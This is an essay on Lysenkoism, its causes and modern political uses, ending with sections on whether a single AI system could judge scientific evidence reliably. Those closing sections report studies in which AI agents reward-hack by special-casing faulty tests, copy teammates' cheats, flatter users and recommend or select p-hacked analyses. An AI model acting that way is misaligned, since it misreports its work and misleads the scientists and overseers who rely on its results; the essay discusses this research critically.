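The Soviet evidence does not support the most serious accusation against Lysenkoism, that it killed millions of people by causing famine. The government ordered farms to vernalize seed only in 1931, a year before the famine of 1932–33 began. By 1934 about a million hectares were under vernalized crops, roughly 1% of the land the country cultivated in 1940, and the area in 1932 was presumably smaller. Even if every vernalized field had failed, the country would have lost about 1% of its harvest, which is too little to explain the deaths of about six million people.

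Collectivization and the seizure of grain explain far more of the famine than Lysenko does. In a May 1928 speech, Stalin complained that grain production had returned to its prewar level but only half as much reached the market, because peasants were eating more of what they grew. He wanted that grain to feed the growing cities and to trade abroad for industrial equipment. The state took it by force, and 60% of peasants were on collective farms by 1932. Many peasants killed their animals and destroyed crops in protest. In Ukraine, grain yields fell by about 10% a year in 1931–32, and the state kept taking grain from the smaller harvests. Drought worsened the famine. Lysenko gained more from the famine than he contributed to it, because it made officials more willing to try his quick remedies.

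When famine returned in 1946–47, it killed about two million people. The main causes were the devastation of the war, a severe drought and state policy, although Lysenko had by then been president of VASKhNIL for eight years. The state continued to take produce from the farms to pay for heavy industry and weapons, and in 1946 it cut back the private plots on which many families depended for food. The grain yield was 47% below its 1940 level, a far larger drop than vernalization could have caused. Lysenko's methods wasted seed and labour in a hungry country, and some people may have died as a result, but far fewer than two million.

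### China's famine of 1959–1961

The accusation is stronger in China, where the methods came before the famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize rapidly and merge peasant households into large communes. The party ordered the communes to plant crops much closer together and plough far deeper than usual. Close planting drew on Lysenko's claim that members of a species do not compete with one another. Deep ploughing owed more to another Soviet agronomist, Terentii Maltsev. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

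Close planting could leave less food even where it did not lower the harvest, because it used more grain as seed. In an invented example, a field takes 100 kg of seed and yields 750 kg of grain, which leaves 650 kg to eat. If a commune sows 500 kg on the same field and competition between the plants keeps the yield at 750 kg, only 250 kg is left. In practice crowded plants often yielded less, because they shaded one another, fell over or rotted. Ploughing too deep buried fertile soil under poor subsoil and took weeks of labour.

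Other policies would have caused a terrible famine in China even if peasants had planted at the usual distance. The party had moved millions of them from the fields to iron furnaces and dam building, so crops went unharvested. Local officials competed to report record yields, and the state set its grain quotas by those reports. It took so much of the reduced harvest of 1959 that many villages had almost nothing left, and it kept exporting grain while people starved.

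Close planting also made the false reports easier to believe. Officials who had been told that crowding multiplies the harvest had less reason to doubt a claim of ten times the normal yield. Some communes moved ripe plants from several fields into one to impress visitors. The theory may therefore have caused more deaths through the quotas than through the lost grain.

The timing of the recovery doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because in the early 1960s the government both relaxed several policies and began importing grain. But even a small share of the deaths is a great many people. If thirty million died and the planting methods caused one in thirty of those deaths, they killed a million people.

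## Why it happened: explanations tested against other Soviet sciences

Historians still disagree about why a government that spent so heavily on science banned one of its strongest fields. They have offered five main explanations: Marxist ideology, Stalin's patronage, the demand for quick practical results, the merging of party and scientific institutions, and social conflict over who counted as an expert. All five fit the history of Soviet genetics, so that history alone cannot show which mattered most. Comparisons with other sciences can help, because the same party treated physicists, astronomers and plant collectors differently.

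### Five explanations

The oldest explanation is ideology. Marxists hoped to create a new kind of human being by changing the conditions of life, so some disliked a theory in which good conditions don't change heredity. Young complains that nearly every account he had read before 1976, including Medvedev's, concluded that science goes wrong when ideology gets into it.

Other writers see Stalin himself as the main cause, since he gave Lysenko seed, edited his speech and promised him the party's support. Young says the *New York Review of Books* turned down an essay it had commissioned from him in 1971, partly because he had not put the main emphasis on Stalin's abuse of power.

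In *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), the American historian David Joravsky argued that Lysenko rose because officials in an agricultural crisis wanted immediate remedies and had no patience with cautious specialists. The Norwegian historian of science Nils Roll-Hansen, in *Epilogue to Lysenko debate* (2010), traces this pressure to the science policy of the 1920s and 1930s, which included a "practice criterion of truth" that held that the best test of a theory is its short-term contribution to economic growth. Many scientists accepted this idea themselves. Roll-Hansen (2013) calls Stalin's wilfulness "hardly a sufficient explanation", because Stalin could make such a mistake only after decades of this policy had distorted the judgment of the scientific establishment. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* quotes his summary of the affair as "how bad science grew out of good".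 He points out that Lysenko began in plant physiology, where specialists abroad respected his work on vernalization until well after the war.

Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* describes a symbiosis in which officials and scientists both built the system of control and both exploited it, rather than a conflict between officials and scientists defending their independence. *Reading :: Stalinist Science* (Spinuzzi, 2017) summarises how this system developed. In the 1920s each field had a leading spokesman with patrons in several government agencies, such as Vavilov for plant science and Abram Ioffe for physics. Changes of leadership in 1929–30 and then the Great Terror removed those patrons, and by the late 1930s only the party's Central Committee was left as a patron. Scientists who competed for posts and money now had to win over the same few officials, and political accusations became a normal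 way to do it. Lysenko was unusually good at using this existing tactic.

Levins and Lewontin, the biologists who examined the wheat statistics, argued that several causes worked together, and gave class more weight than others had. Most senior scientists of 1930 came from the educated middle class of tsarist Russia, and many had opposed the Bolsheviks in 1917. The state kept them on because it had nobody else. In 1928 it put a group of mining engineers on trial for sabotage at Shakhty, and a wider campaign against "old bourgeois specialists" followed. Lysenko was a peasant's son, so officials who distrusted professors could trust him. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov write that the campaign, together with a shortage of staff for the new institutes, sped up his promotion.

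Young draws a parallel with economics. In the planning debates of the 1920s, economists who stressed the limits on what a plan could achieve were called "geneticists", though the name had nothing to do with genes, and those who stressed human will were called "teleologists". Stalin sided with the teleologists on grain in 1928, and twenty years later he again sided with the people who promised that effort could overcome a natural limit.

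### Physics and the bomb

Party philosophers criticized modern physics at least as much as genetics. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for what an atom will do, and in relativity, lengths and times depend on how the observer is moving. Critics called both theories idealist, the charge Prezent had made against Kol'tsov. After the August session, officials and some physicists prepared a similar meeting on physics for March 1949, then cancelled it shortly before it was due to open.

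The best-known account is in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Lavrentii Beria, who supervised the atomic project for Stalin, asked Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, whether the two theories really were idealist. Kurchatov answered that if the country rejected them, it would also have to reject the bomb, which it first tested in August 1949. The story comes from later recollections, so the exact words are uncertain, but Borinskaya and colleagues also attribute the cancellation to the military importance of nuclear research.

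Physics shared most of the conditions that historians blame for the fate of genetics. Physicists worked under the same official philosophy, dictator and employer. Many came from the distrusted classes; Kapitsa, for example, was the son of a tsarist military engineer and had spent more than ten years at Cambridge. The police also jailed Lev Landau for a year in 1938–39, and several of his former colleagues in Kharkov were shot. So even together, ideology, dictatorship, central funding and class hostility did not have to lead to a ban on the best available theory.

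The demand for practical results also applied to physics, where it protected good theory. Officials could see for themselves whether a bomb exploded. The effect of a seed treatment, however, is a small difference between averages that weather and soil easily hide, and the government learned about it from farm chairmen and from Lysenko. If officials had judged vernalization by its practical results, they would have dropped it by 1936, when Konstantinov published his figures. Roll-Hansen notes that officials assessed success "politically", and this seems to have done more damage than the demand for practical results.

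We cannot conclude from the physics case that the bomb alone saved quantum theory, because physics and genetics differed in other ways. Stalin had believed in the inheritance of acquired characters since his youth, but he had no comparable belief about physics, and no physicist had offered him a rival theory that promised miraculous results. A case within genetics comes closer to isolating the effect of military value. Spinuzzi, citing Krementsov's book, reports that a geneticist whose department the authorities had closed wrote to Stalin about the possible military importance of genetic work on microbes, and that the letter was effective. This geneticist faced the same ideology, and the same views on heredity from Stalin, as every other geneticist. It is only one letter, but it suggests that the leadership would tolerate a theory it had condemned if the theory might lead to a weapon.

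### Cosmology without a purge

If ideology had been the main cause, cosmology should have suffered more than genetics. Neither Marx nor Engels lived to read about genes, but Engels had written at length about the universe. Kragh (2012) describes his reasoning in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*. Nineteenth-century physicists had concluded that the universe is running down toward a state in which nothing more can happen. An infinitely old universe would already have reached that state, so ours must have had a beginning. Engels thought that a beginning implied a God, so he held that the universe was infinite and eternal. Lenin adopted this view, and it became party doctrine.

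The theory now called the big bang gives the universe a finite age, and Georges Lemaître, who first proposed it, was a Catholic priest. Andrei Zhdanov attacked Lemaître by name in June 1947. Western astronomers took the redshift of light from distant galaxies as evidence that space is expanding. In December 1948 a conference in Leningrad instructed astronomers to find a materialist explanation for the redshift.

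Even so, Kragh finds no postwar purge in Soviet astronomy and no equivalent of Lysenko. The party was much less interested in the universe than in heredity. He also finds that between 1934 and 1958 no Soviet scientist published a model of the whole universe like those Western cosmologists discussed. No rule forbade it, but researchers avoided the subject because it was dangerous. Landau and Evgenii Lifshitz still covered such models in their physics textbooks, treating them as mathematics. Soviet cosmology began to flourish in the 1960s.

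Ideology and fear were enough to empty cosmology, a small field, but they did not put a false science in its place. One likely reason is that nobody could promise Stalin that cosmology would produce more grain. This supports Joravsky and Roll-Hansen's emphasis on the demand for quick results. But that demand cannot explain everything the party did, because it also ruled on linguistics and physiology, which had no bearing on harvests. By then the party had a procedure for settling scientific disputes and used it widely.

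Scientists in those fields also learned to satisfy the procedure while giving up little. According to Krementsov, leaders in medicine, psychology and education relabelled their existing programmes as Michurinist after the August session. Many resolutions condemned people whom the Central Committee had already dismissed. He concludes that the revision was mostly rhetorical outside agriculture. This conclusion understates what happened to cell biologists and physiologists in 1950, but his evidence shows that leading scientists could use their position in the system to limit the damage as well as to cause it.

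### Vavilov's programme and an earlier miracle method

Vavilov's career is evidence against central funding as the cause, because it shows that one funder and one dominant scientist did not have to lead to suppression. In the early 1930s he headed the state-funded network of plant institutes and stations, and he could have denied Lysenko money. Instead he recommended Lysenko for a prize. In 1939, when Vavilov had lost much of his power, he asked only for a second journal alongside Lysenko's.

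This comparison is also limited because Vavilov was at his most powerful while scientists still had several patrons and regular contact with colleagues abroad. It does not show that his arrangements would have been safe without them. Central funding did not cause the error, but it helped the error spread, and Vavilov's network made Lysenko's takeover quicker. By the end of 1940, deJong-Lambert and Krementsov write, Lysenko and his closest allies ran virtually all the major centres of genetics and plant breeding in the two academies, including the institute of Kol'tsov, who had died that year. Only a few university laboratories and departments remained outside their control.

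Early in the century, Nikolai Demchinsky and his son Boris promoted a new way of growing cereals, in beds, as a cure for Russia's food shortages, but it failed to win support. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov introduce a study in which Olga Elina examines why the Demchinskys' panacea was rejected when Lysenko's was adopted, and uses the contrast to show how much the scientific community helped Lysenko. Hunger and a bold promise were evidently not enough to get a method adopted. In 1929 four leading specialists called vernalization promising, and Vavilov later praised its yields. However, their misjudgment is hard to separate from their dependence on a government that had staked its reputation on the answer. The specialists who judged the Demchinskys were not in that position.

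The five explanations therefore apply to different stages. The demand for quick results best explains Lysenko's rise before 1935, though the campaign against the old specialists also contributed. The loss of all patrons but one explains how he could take over a whole field. Stalin's own beliefs explain why the party ruled for Lysenko in 1948 instead of leaving two schools in place, but not why Khrushchev kept supporting him for years after Stalin died. Marxist philosophy contributed least, since Prezent could use it to defend either side, but it let Lysenko present scientific disagreement as disloyalty.

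### Bernal and Polanyi on planned science

British scientists were arguing about the Soviet system before the ban on genetics. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Communist, wrote in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that capitalist countries wasted their researchers because companies kept results secret, laboratories duplicated each other's work, and governments gave generous funding mainly to military research. He wanted governments to spend far more on science and to plan it around human needs, and he admired the Soviet Union for attempting this.

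His best-known opponent was Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist in Manchester. When Polanyi visited Moscow in 1935, the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that pure science was a symptom of class society. Bukharin expected that scientists under socialism would voluntarily work on the problems of the current five-year plan. Polanyi spent much of the next three decades arguing against this idea.

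He gave the clearest version in his 1962 essay "The Republic of Science", which compares research to many helpers trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, they will get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If a supervisor directs every move, the group is limited to what one person can notice. They do best when they all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another. Each time someone fits a piece, the others see what has become possible and adjust, and nobody needs to know the final picture.

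In Polanyi's analogy, published results correspond to the visible puzzle. Scientists choose their own problems based on what others have found, and their results change what others try next. An authority that assigns the problems loses most of this information, because it is spread among thousands of specialists. He thought standards could work the same way. No one can judge all of science, but a plant physiologist can judge much of genetics, and a geneticist can judge some biochemistry. These overlaps connect the whole of science without a central authority.

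Some invented numbers show why it matters that the judges are independent. Suppose that a funder wrongly turns down a good proposal 30% of the time. If its author can apply to four funders who decide separately, the chance that all of them refuse is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

If all four follow the same ruling, the chance is still 30%. Chailakhyan's career in the 1930s depended on this difference, since a second institute could hire him after the first had dismissed him. But independence also has a cost. If each funder wrongly accepts a worthless proposal 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of the four pays for it is

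1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Polanyi's system therefore funds more bad ideas than a single equally competent funder would, and it depends on other scientists to expose them afterwards, so Bernal's complaint about waste was reasonable.

Soviet genetics seemed to prove Polanyi right, and Bernal weakened his own side further by defending Lysenko. Young writes that by the 1957 edition of *Science in History*, Bernal was halfway through a "very graceful and self-forgiving climb-down".

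Soviet successes are a problem for Polanyi, however. Musgrave quotes the writer Simon Ings, who says that by 1953 the country had the largest and best-funded scientific establishment in history, which was "at once the glory and the laughing stock of the intellectual world." The Soviet Union later launched the first satellite and the first man into space, and physicists who had worked under Stalin won Nobel prizes. Kragh uses Kojevnikov's name for this combination of repression and achievement, the "main paradox of Soviet science". Some researchers worked as prisoners in police-run laboratories called *sharashki*, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the work on the satellite.

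Bombs and rockets are unusually well suited to planning. After August 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb could work, and spies had supplied details of the American design. Engineers could divide the work into parts and test whether the result worked. Plans are less useful when nobody knows yet what there is to find. Soviet officials also controlled how resources were allocated in physics but mostly let physicists decide which equations were right. In biology, officials controlled both the resources and the decisions about which theories were right. Polanyi's argument is therefore weak as a claim that planned research fails, but much stronger as a warning against letting planners decide what is true. Bernal's proposal did not adequately address who would tell the planners that the science behind their plan was wrong.

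Roll-Hansen suggests a compromise in which governments and companies steer applied research and development, but basic research has enough autonomy to criticise them. In *On the philosophical roots of today's science policy*, Roll-Hansen (2015) adds that the Soviet Union was a pioneer of the state-run "big science" that other countries adopted later, so the problem is not peculiar to dictatorships. But his division would not have stopped vernalization. Chilling seed was applied research from the beginning, so he would have allowed the government to steer it, as it did. Vernalization needed a yield trial run by people with no stake in the result.

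### Eight features of the failure

Comparing Soviet biology with other Soviet sciences suggests that eight features together let a false doctrine win and then kept it in place. The table compares biology after 1948, when it was at its worst, with physics in the same period, and uses earlier examples where they are clearer.

| Feature | Genetics and plant breeding | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A judge unable to assess the science | Stalin ruled on heredity without citing an experiment | Officials could not follow the theory but could see whether a bomb worked |
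| 2. Results reported by people dependent on the judge | Farm chairmen and Lysenko reported on his methods | Physicists depended on Beria, but nobody could fake an explosion |
| 3. Preference for welcome or quick answers | Lysenko's two to three years beat the geneticists' four to five | The government was in just as much of a hurry |
| 4. One error shared by every institute | Institutes and colleges had to adopt the same doctrine | No official theory replaced quantum mechanics |
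| 5. One employer and publisher | The state | The state |
| 6. Punishment of dissent | Defending genes cost people their posts | Arrests in the 1930s, but quantum theory did not become an offence |
| 7. Destruction of rival teaching and materials | Officials withdrew textbooks, and laboratories destroyed fly strains | Textbooks stayed in use |
| 8. Isolation from foreign science | Severe after 1939, with a short thaw after the war | Severe, though spies brought in some results |

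Soviet physics had the same employer as biology, the same haste and much of the same isolation, so those conditions alone were not enough to cause Lysenkoism. Physics differed most clearly in the reports that reached the leadership and in having no official doctrine that every institute had to share.

The first three features explain how Lysenko's claims won approval. A ruler who cannot follow the evidence has to rely on reports, and people whose careers depend on him tend to report what he wants to hear. The shared doctrine then made agreement worthless as evidence, because another institute's confirmation adds something only if the institute reached it independently rather than under orders to believe it. The last four features kept biologists who saw the error from correcting it.

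Lysenkoism did worse where some of these features were missing. It made little progress in East Germany, whose biologists could leave for the West, and it faded in Japan, where biologists could drop it without punishment.

Because the list comes from a single disaster, it cannot show whether all eight features are necessary, or how bad things would get with only five. But none of the features is specific to wheat or Marxism, so one can look for them elsewhere, including in research run by one AI system.

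### Lysenko's name in present-day politics

Americans applied the case to their own country almost immediately. In the late 1940s Muller, Dobzhansky and their colleague Leslie Dunn compared Lysenkoism with creationists' rejection of evolution. According to Roll-Hansen, critics accused them of arrogance. Young, writing from the left in 1978, compared it with the anti-communist purges of the McCarthy years, when thousands of American intellectuals and cultural workers lost their livelihoods.

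People on opposing sides of disputes over science still invoke Lysenko. *Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science* invokes him to criticize diversity requirements in American research grants, and Salmon and Jussim's *Lysenkoism then and now* does so to criticize censorious social norms in science. In *Bhattacharya is the New Lysenko*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2025) compares Lysenko to Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. She notes that Bhattacharya had accused his own opponents of Lysenkoism several times. Gorski (2026), in *Devastation of NIH-funded clinical trials*, calls the Trump administration's termination of clinical trials "Lysenkoism 2.0".

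Writers who use the case as a warning often exaggerate it. Grimes (2025) writes in *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* that about 3,000 scientists were executed or imprisoned after 1948 and that Lysenko's methods led to mass starvation in the Soviet Union. The counts of dismissals and the causes of the Soviet famines support neither claim.

The largest current dispute concerns a rule that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed on 29 May 2026. According to *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* (Henthorne, Vernick and colleagues, 2026), senior political appointees would have to approve grants, and peer review, the assessment of proposals by other researchers, would be purely advisory. Agencies could end a grant midway because their priorities had changed, including after a change of political leadership. Researchers could not spend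 federal money on collaboration with certain foreign countries. The rule would also require that awards "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" (Debevoise, *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration*, 2026).

The government argues that elected leaders answer for how public money is spent. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) lists its aims as transparency, accountability, and preventing waste and unlawful discrimination. The Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026) concedes that the existing merit review system has become slow and averse to risk, and that most of the money goes to large, well-connected institutions.

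*Here's what happens when you put politicians in charge of science* (Saey, 2026) compares the proposal with Lysenko's history. It resembles that history in three of the eight features: appointees without the relevant training could overrule specialists, they would have a reason to prefer politically welcome topics, and some foreign contacts would become harder. *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change* (Kovac, 2026) reports a similar objection from the physicist Wolfgang Ketterle. He works on quantum science, which the administration now favours, and pointed out that researchers needed twenty years to lay its foundations before anyone could see that it might lead to new technologies.

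The comparison is weak in other respects. The rule concerns how grants are allocated and does not name a correct theory that every laboratory must teach. An American researcher who loses a grant can apply to a foundation, a company or a foreign university, and can publish a complaint about the decision without risking prison. *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) counts nearly 500,000 public comments on the rule. An analysis that Kovac cites found 94% of the first 300,000 or so opposed, though people who comment are not a random sample. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports threats of lawsuits, whereas Zhebrak and his colleagues had no court to go to in 1948.

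Soviet biologists also had no legislature that could overrule the leadership. In the United States, Congress barred the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in September 2026 from finalising its proposed grants rule before 11 December, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule. The National Science Foundation, a large federal funder, read thousands of comments on its own draft guidance and removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal.

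Control over grants can still come close to suppression where the federal government is almost the only funder. If nobody will fund a study that might make a policy look bad, its result stays unknown even though nobody banned it, much as Soviet cosmologists went quiet without a rule against their work. How close the United States comes to this depends on how many fields have another source of money and on what individual agencies do. AIBS reports that several agencies are writing parts of the rule into their own policies while the block on OMB is in force.

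## Would one AI system judge evidence better than the Soviet authorities did?

Here, "one AI system" means one trained AI model, or many copies of it, proposing hypotheses, allocating resources and judging results for most research. The copies would all have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, though each could have its own instructions and its own problem to work on. A thousand laboratories could each consult a different copy and still rely on the same model to judge their results.

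No single AI system runs scientific research today. Several companies sell competing models, and people still award grants and edit journals. But as Singer and Garzino Demo point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), developers mostly build and rank single models, and many describe their goal as one superhuman system. Tests of today's models can only suggest how such a system would behave, because they involve far smaller tasks than running science.

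Four of the eight features of the Soviet failure concern how people judged evidence. The ruler could not assess the science, the people who reported results depended on him, he preferred answers that were welcome or quick, and every institute had to share one error.

### Competence and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Stalin ruled on heredity without citing an experiment, and Lysenko, whom he trusted, misunderstood Mendel's ratios. An AI judge would be far more competent. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. A system that can help prove this can presumably follow Mendel's argument.

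People can accept the proof without trusting Alpöge or Claude because it is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The proof has about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, yet Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes several checks on the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the proof on their own machines. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the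 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running similar checks at the University of Waterloo. One of his checkers went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. He published his scripts so anyone can repeat the checks.

People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The post also discusses 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

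The checking programs can also contain mistakes. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend several independent checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. He supervised the writing of a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof.

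Claude therefore helped write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, one of the programs that accepted it. The result does not depend on con-leche, because Lean's official kernel and checkers that predate con-leche also accepted the proof. If Claude had made the same mistake in the proof and in con-leche, these other programs should have exposed it.

A field trial does not allow this kind of check, because most of the evidence is outside the computer. Suppose an AI system reports that chilled seed yielded 15% more at 192 sites. Another program can recalculate the average from the table of harvests, but the table doesn't show whether workers chilled the seed or gave it the better land, or whether someone left out the fields that failed. To find out, people have to inspect the fields or grow the crop again, which takes a season.

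*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) similarly contrasts two kinds of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps). Anyone can immediately test the software that a coding agent writes, but an agent that analyses biological data has no direct access to the experiments that produced the data. The paper warns that such agents could produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them.

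A Soviet editor reversed the reported result of Rédei's 1953 experiment, and readers could not detect this from the printed text. By contrast, if an editor changed a Lean proof so that it no longer proved its theorem, Lean's proof-checking kernel would reject it.

Today's models are also good at ordinary statistics, but they depend on what people have written down. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could reproduce 72 published figures on immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents reproduced every figure the original paper had printed consistently. With only a description of the methods, they got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of the figures, respectively, but almost none of the exact numbers. The errors the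 team inspected came mainly from choices the original researchers had not recorded, such as how they handled missing incomes.

A competent AI system in 1931 would have detected that Lysenko's questionnaire data lacked control plots, and could have designed a proper trial within minutes. But it could not have determined the yield of chilled wheat until someone grew it, and it would have relied on farms to weigh the harvest honestly.

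### Agents that game their grading

Farm chairmen had reason to report good results because officials controlled their careers. A copy of an AI model has no career, but its reports may still be unreliable. Developers train models by scoring their work, and a model can sometimes score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. In an invented example, the program should add two numbers, but one test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent would submit a correct program that fails this test, or report that the test is wrong. A cheating agent would add a special case to the program so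 that it returns 5 for 2 + 2. The experiments' instructions explicitly forbade such special cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

Some agents worked alone, while others belonged to teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, so it rejected honest work and accepted cheating. The table gives the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

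| Situation of the agent | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team's first round, told that code passing the tests is accepted, with no teammates' work to see | 33% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Saw an unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
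| Saw an accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Telling agents the rule for accepting work was enough to start the cheating. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who were not told this and had an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no work carried a label. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

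Models differed widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. For gpt-5.6-terra, a newer OpenAI model, it rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. It would be unwise to make one model the judge of all research just because it behaved well on this test.

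These results weaken the argument that an AI system would report honestly because it has nothing to fear. Vaid's agents faced no punishment for honest work beyond a rejection label, and many cheated anyway. Vaid's warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after. Similarly, in the vernalization campaign, the Soviet government had already approved chilled seed when Konstantinov published his yield figures, and it largely ignored them.

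But cheating in these experiments was much easier to detect than selective reporting by a farm. The evidence was in the code, and an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The questionnaires that farms returned did not show which other farms had failed to send one in. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, which take few resources to run. For a seed treatment, the equivalent of a hidden test would be another trial by people with no stake in the result.

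The habit did not always last, either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates don't measure how often research agents cheat in practice. No one knows whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if developers used them to train the next model. That could matter a great deal for one AI system, since its successors would probably learn from research it had approved.

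### Agreeing with the person who asks

Lysenko offered the government the answers it wanted. AI models have a related tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems approved of users' actions, including unsafe or unethical ones, more often than people did.

Much of this tendency seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from different points in this process. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer because a user objected, while every model with later training sometimes did. When the objection named a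 different answer, most of these models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely. A scientist who objected without evidence could therefore change a well-supported verdict. Developers can change this part of training, which gives some reason for optimism.

In research, a user can get a welcome answer by having the data analysed until something favourable turns up, a practice called p-hacking. Suppose a treatment has no effect and a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by accident. The chance that at least one does is

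1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A researcher who reports only that comparison records the gains and misses the losses, as the survey of farms probably did.

This already happens in companies that use AI to analyse product tests. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), some staff asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether they could justify removing an inconvenient date. In a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with bad readings. Such behaviour is hard to predict. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favourable analyses in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of analyses in another.

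Alizadeh and colleagues examined AI agents' estimates separately from the conclusions the agents drew from them. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that it does in 10% of runs. When told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code reached that conclusion in 90% of runs, though its estimates hardly changed. It had dropped the rule for deciding what counted as support, so anyone who checked only the calculations would have found nothing wrong.

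In another experiment, a stated belief was enough to change the results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave copies of one model opposing views on four questions, including immigration and whether coffee is good for health. They told every copy to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each copy tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap among human researchers with opposing views. Copies reached opposing conclusions even after the team shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes. Lysenko's followers likewise reported benefits from a treatment that did almost nothing.

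Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The team's newer models may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that each of Miao's copies had to pick one result out of 100, which left more room for selection, while Alizadeh's team compared all the estimates an agent produced.

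Reviewers would have struggled to catch the bias in Miao's experiment. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and human experts examined 40 and passed 31 by majority. Reports from both sides passed at similar rates. Most of the analyses were defensible individually, and the bias came from choosing among them.

AI does offer a remedy that the Soviet authorities lacked. A researcher can run an AI analyst many times on the same data and record every analysis it tries, which was impossible with the farm chairmen who reported on harvests. Miao and colleagues use this to estimate how unusual a reported result is among all the reasonable ones. When they applied the method to the human studies of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%. Whether anyone requires this check, and publishes its result when it is unwelcome, depends on who controls the system.

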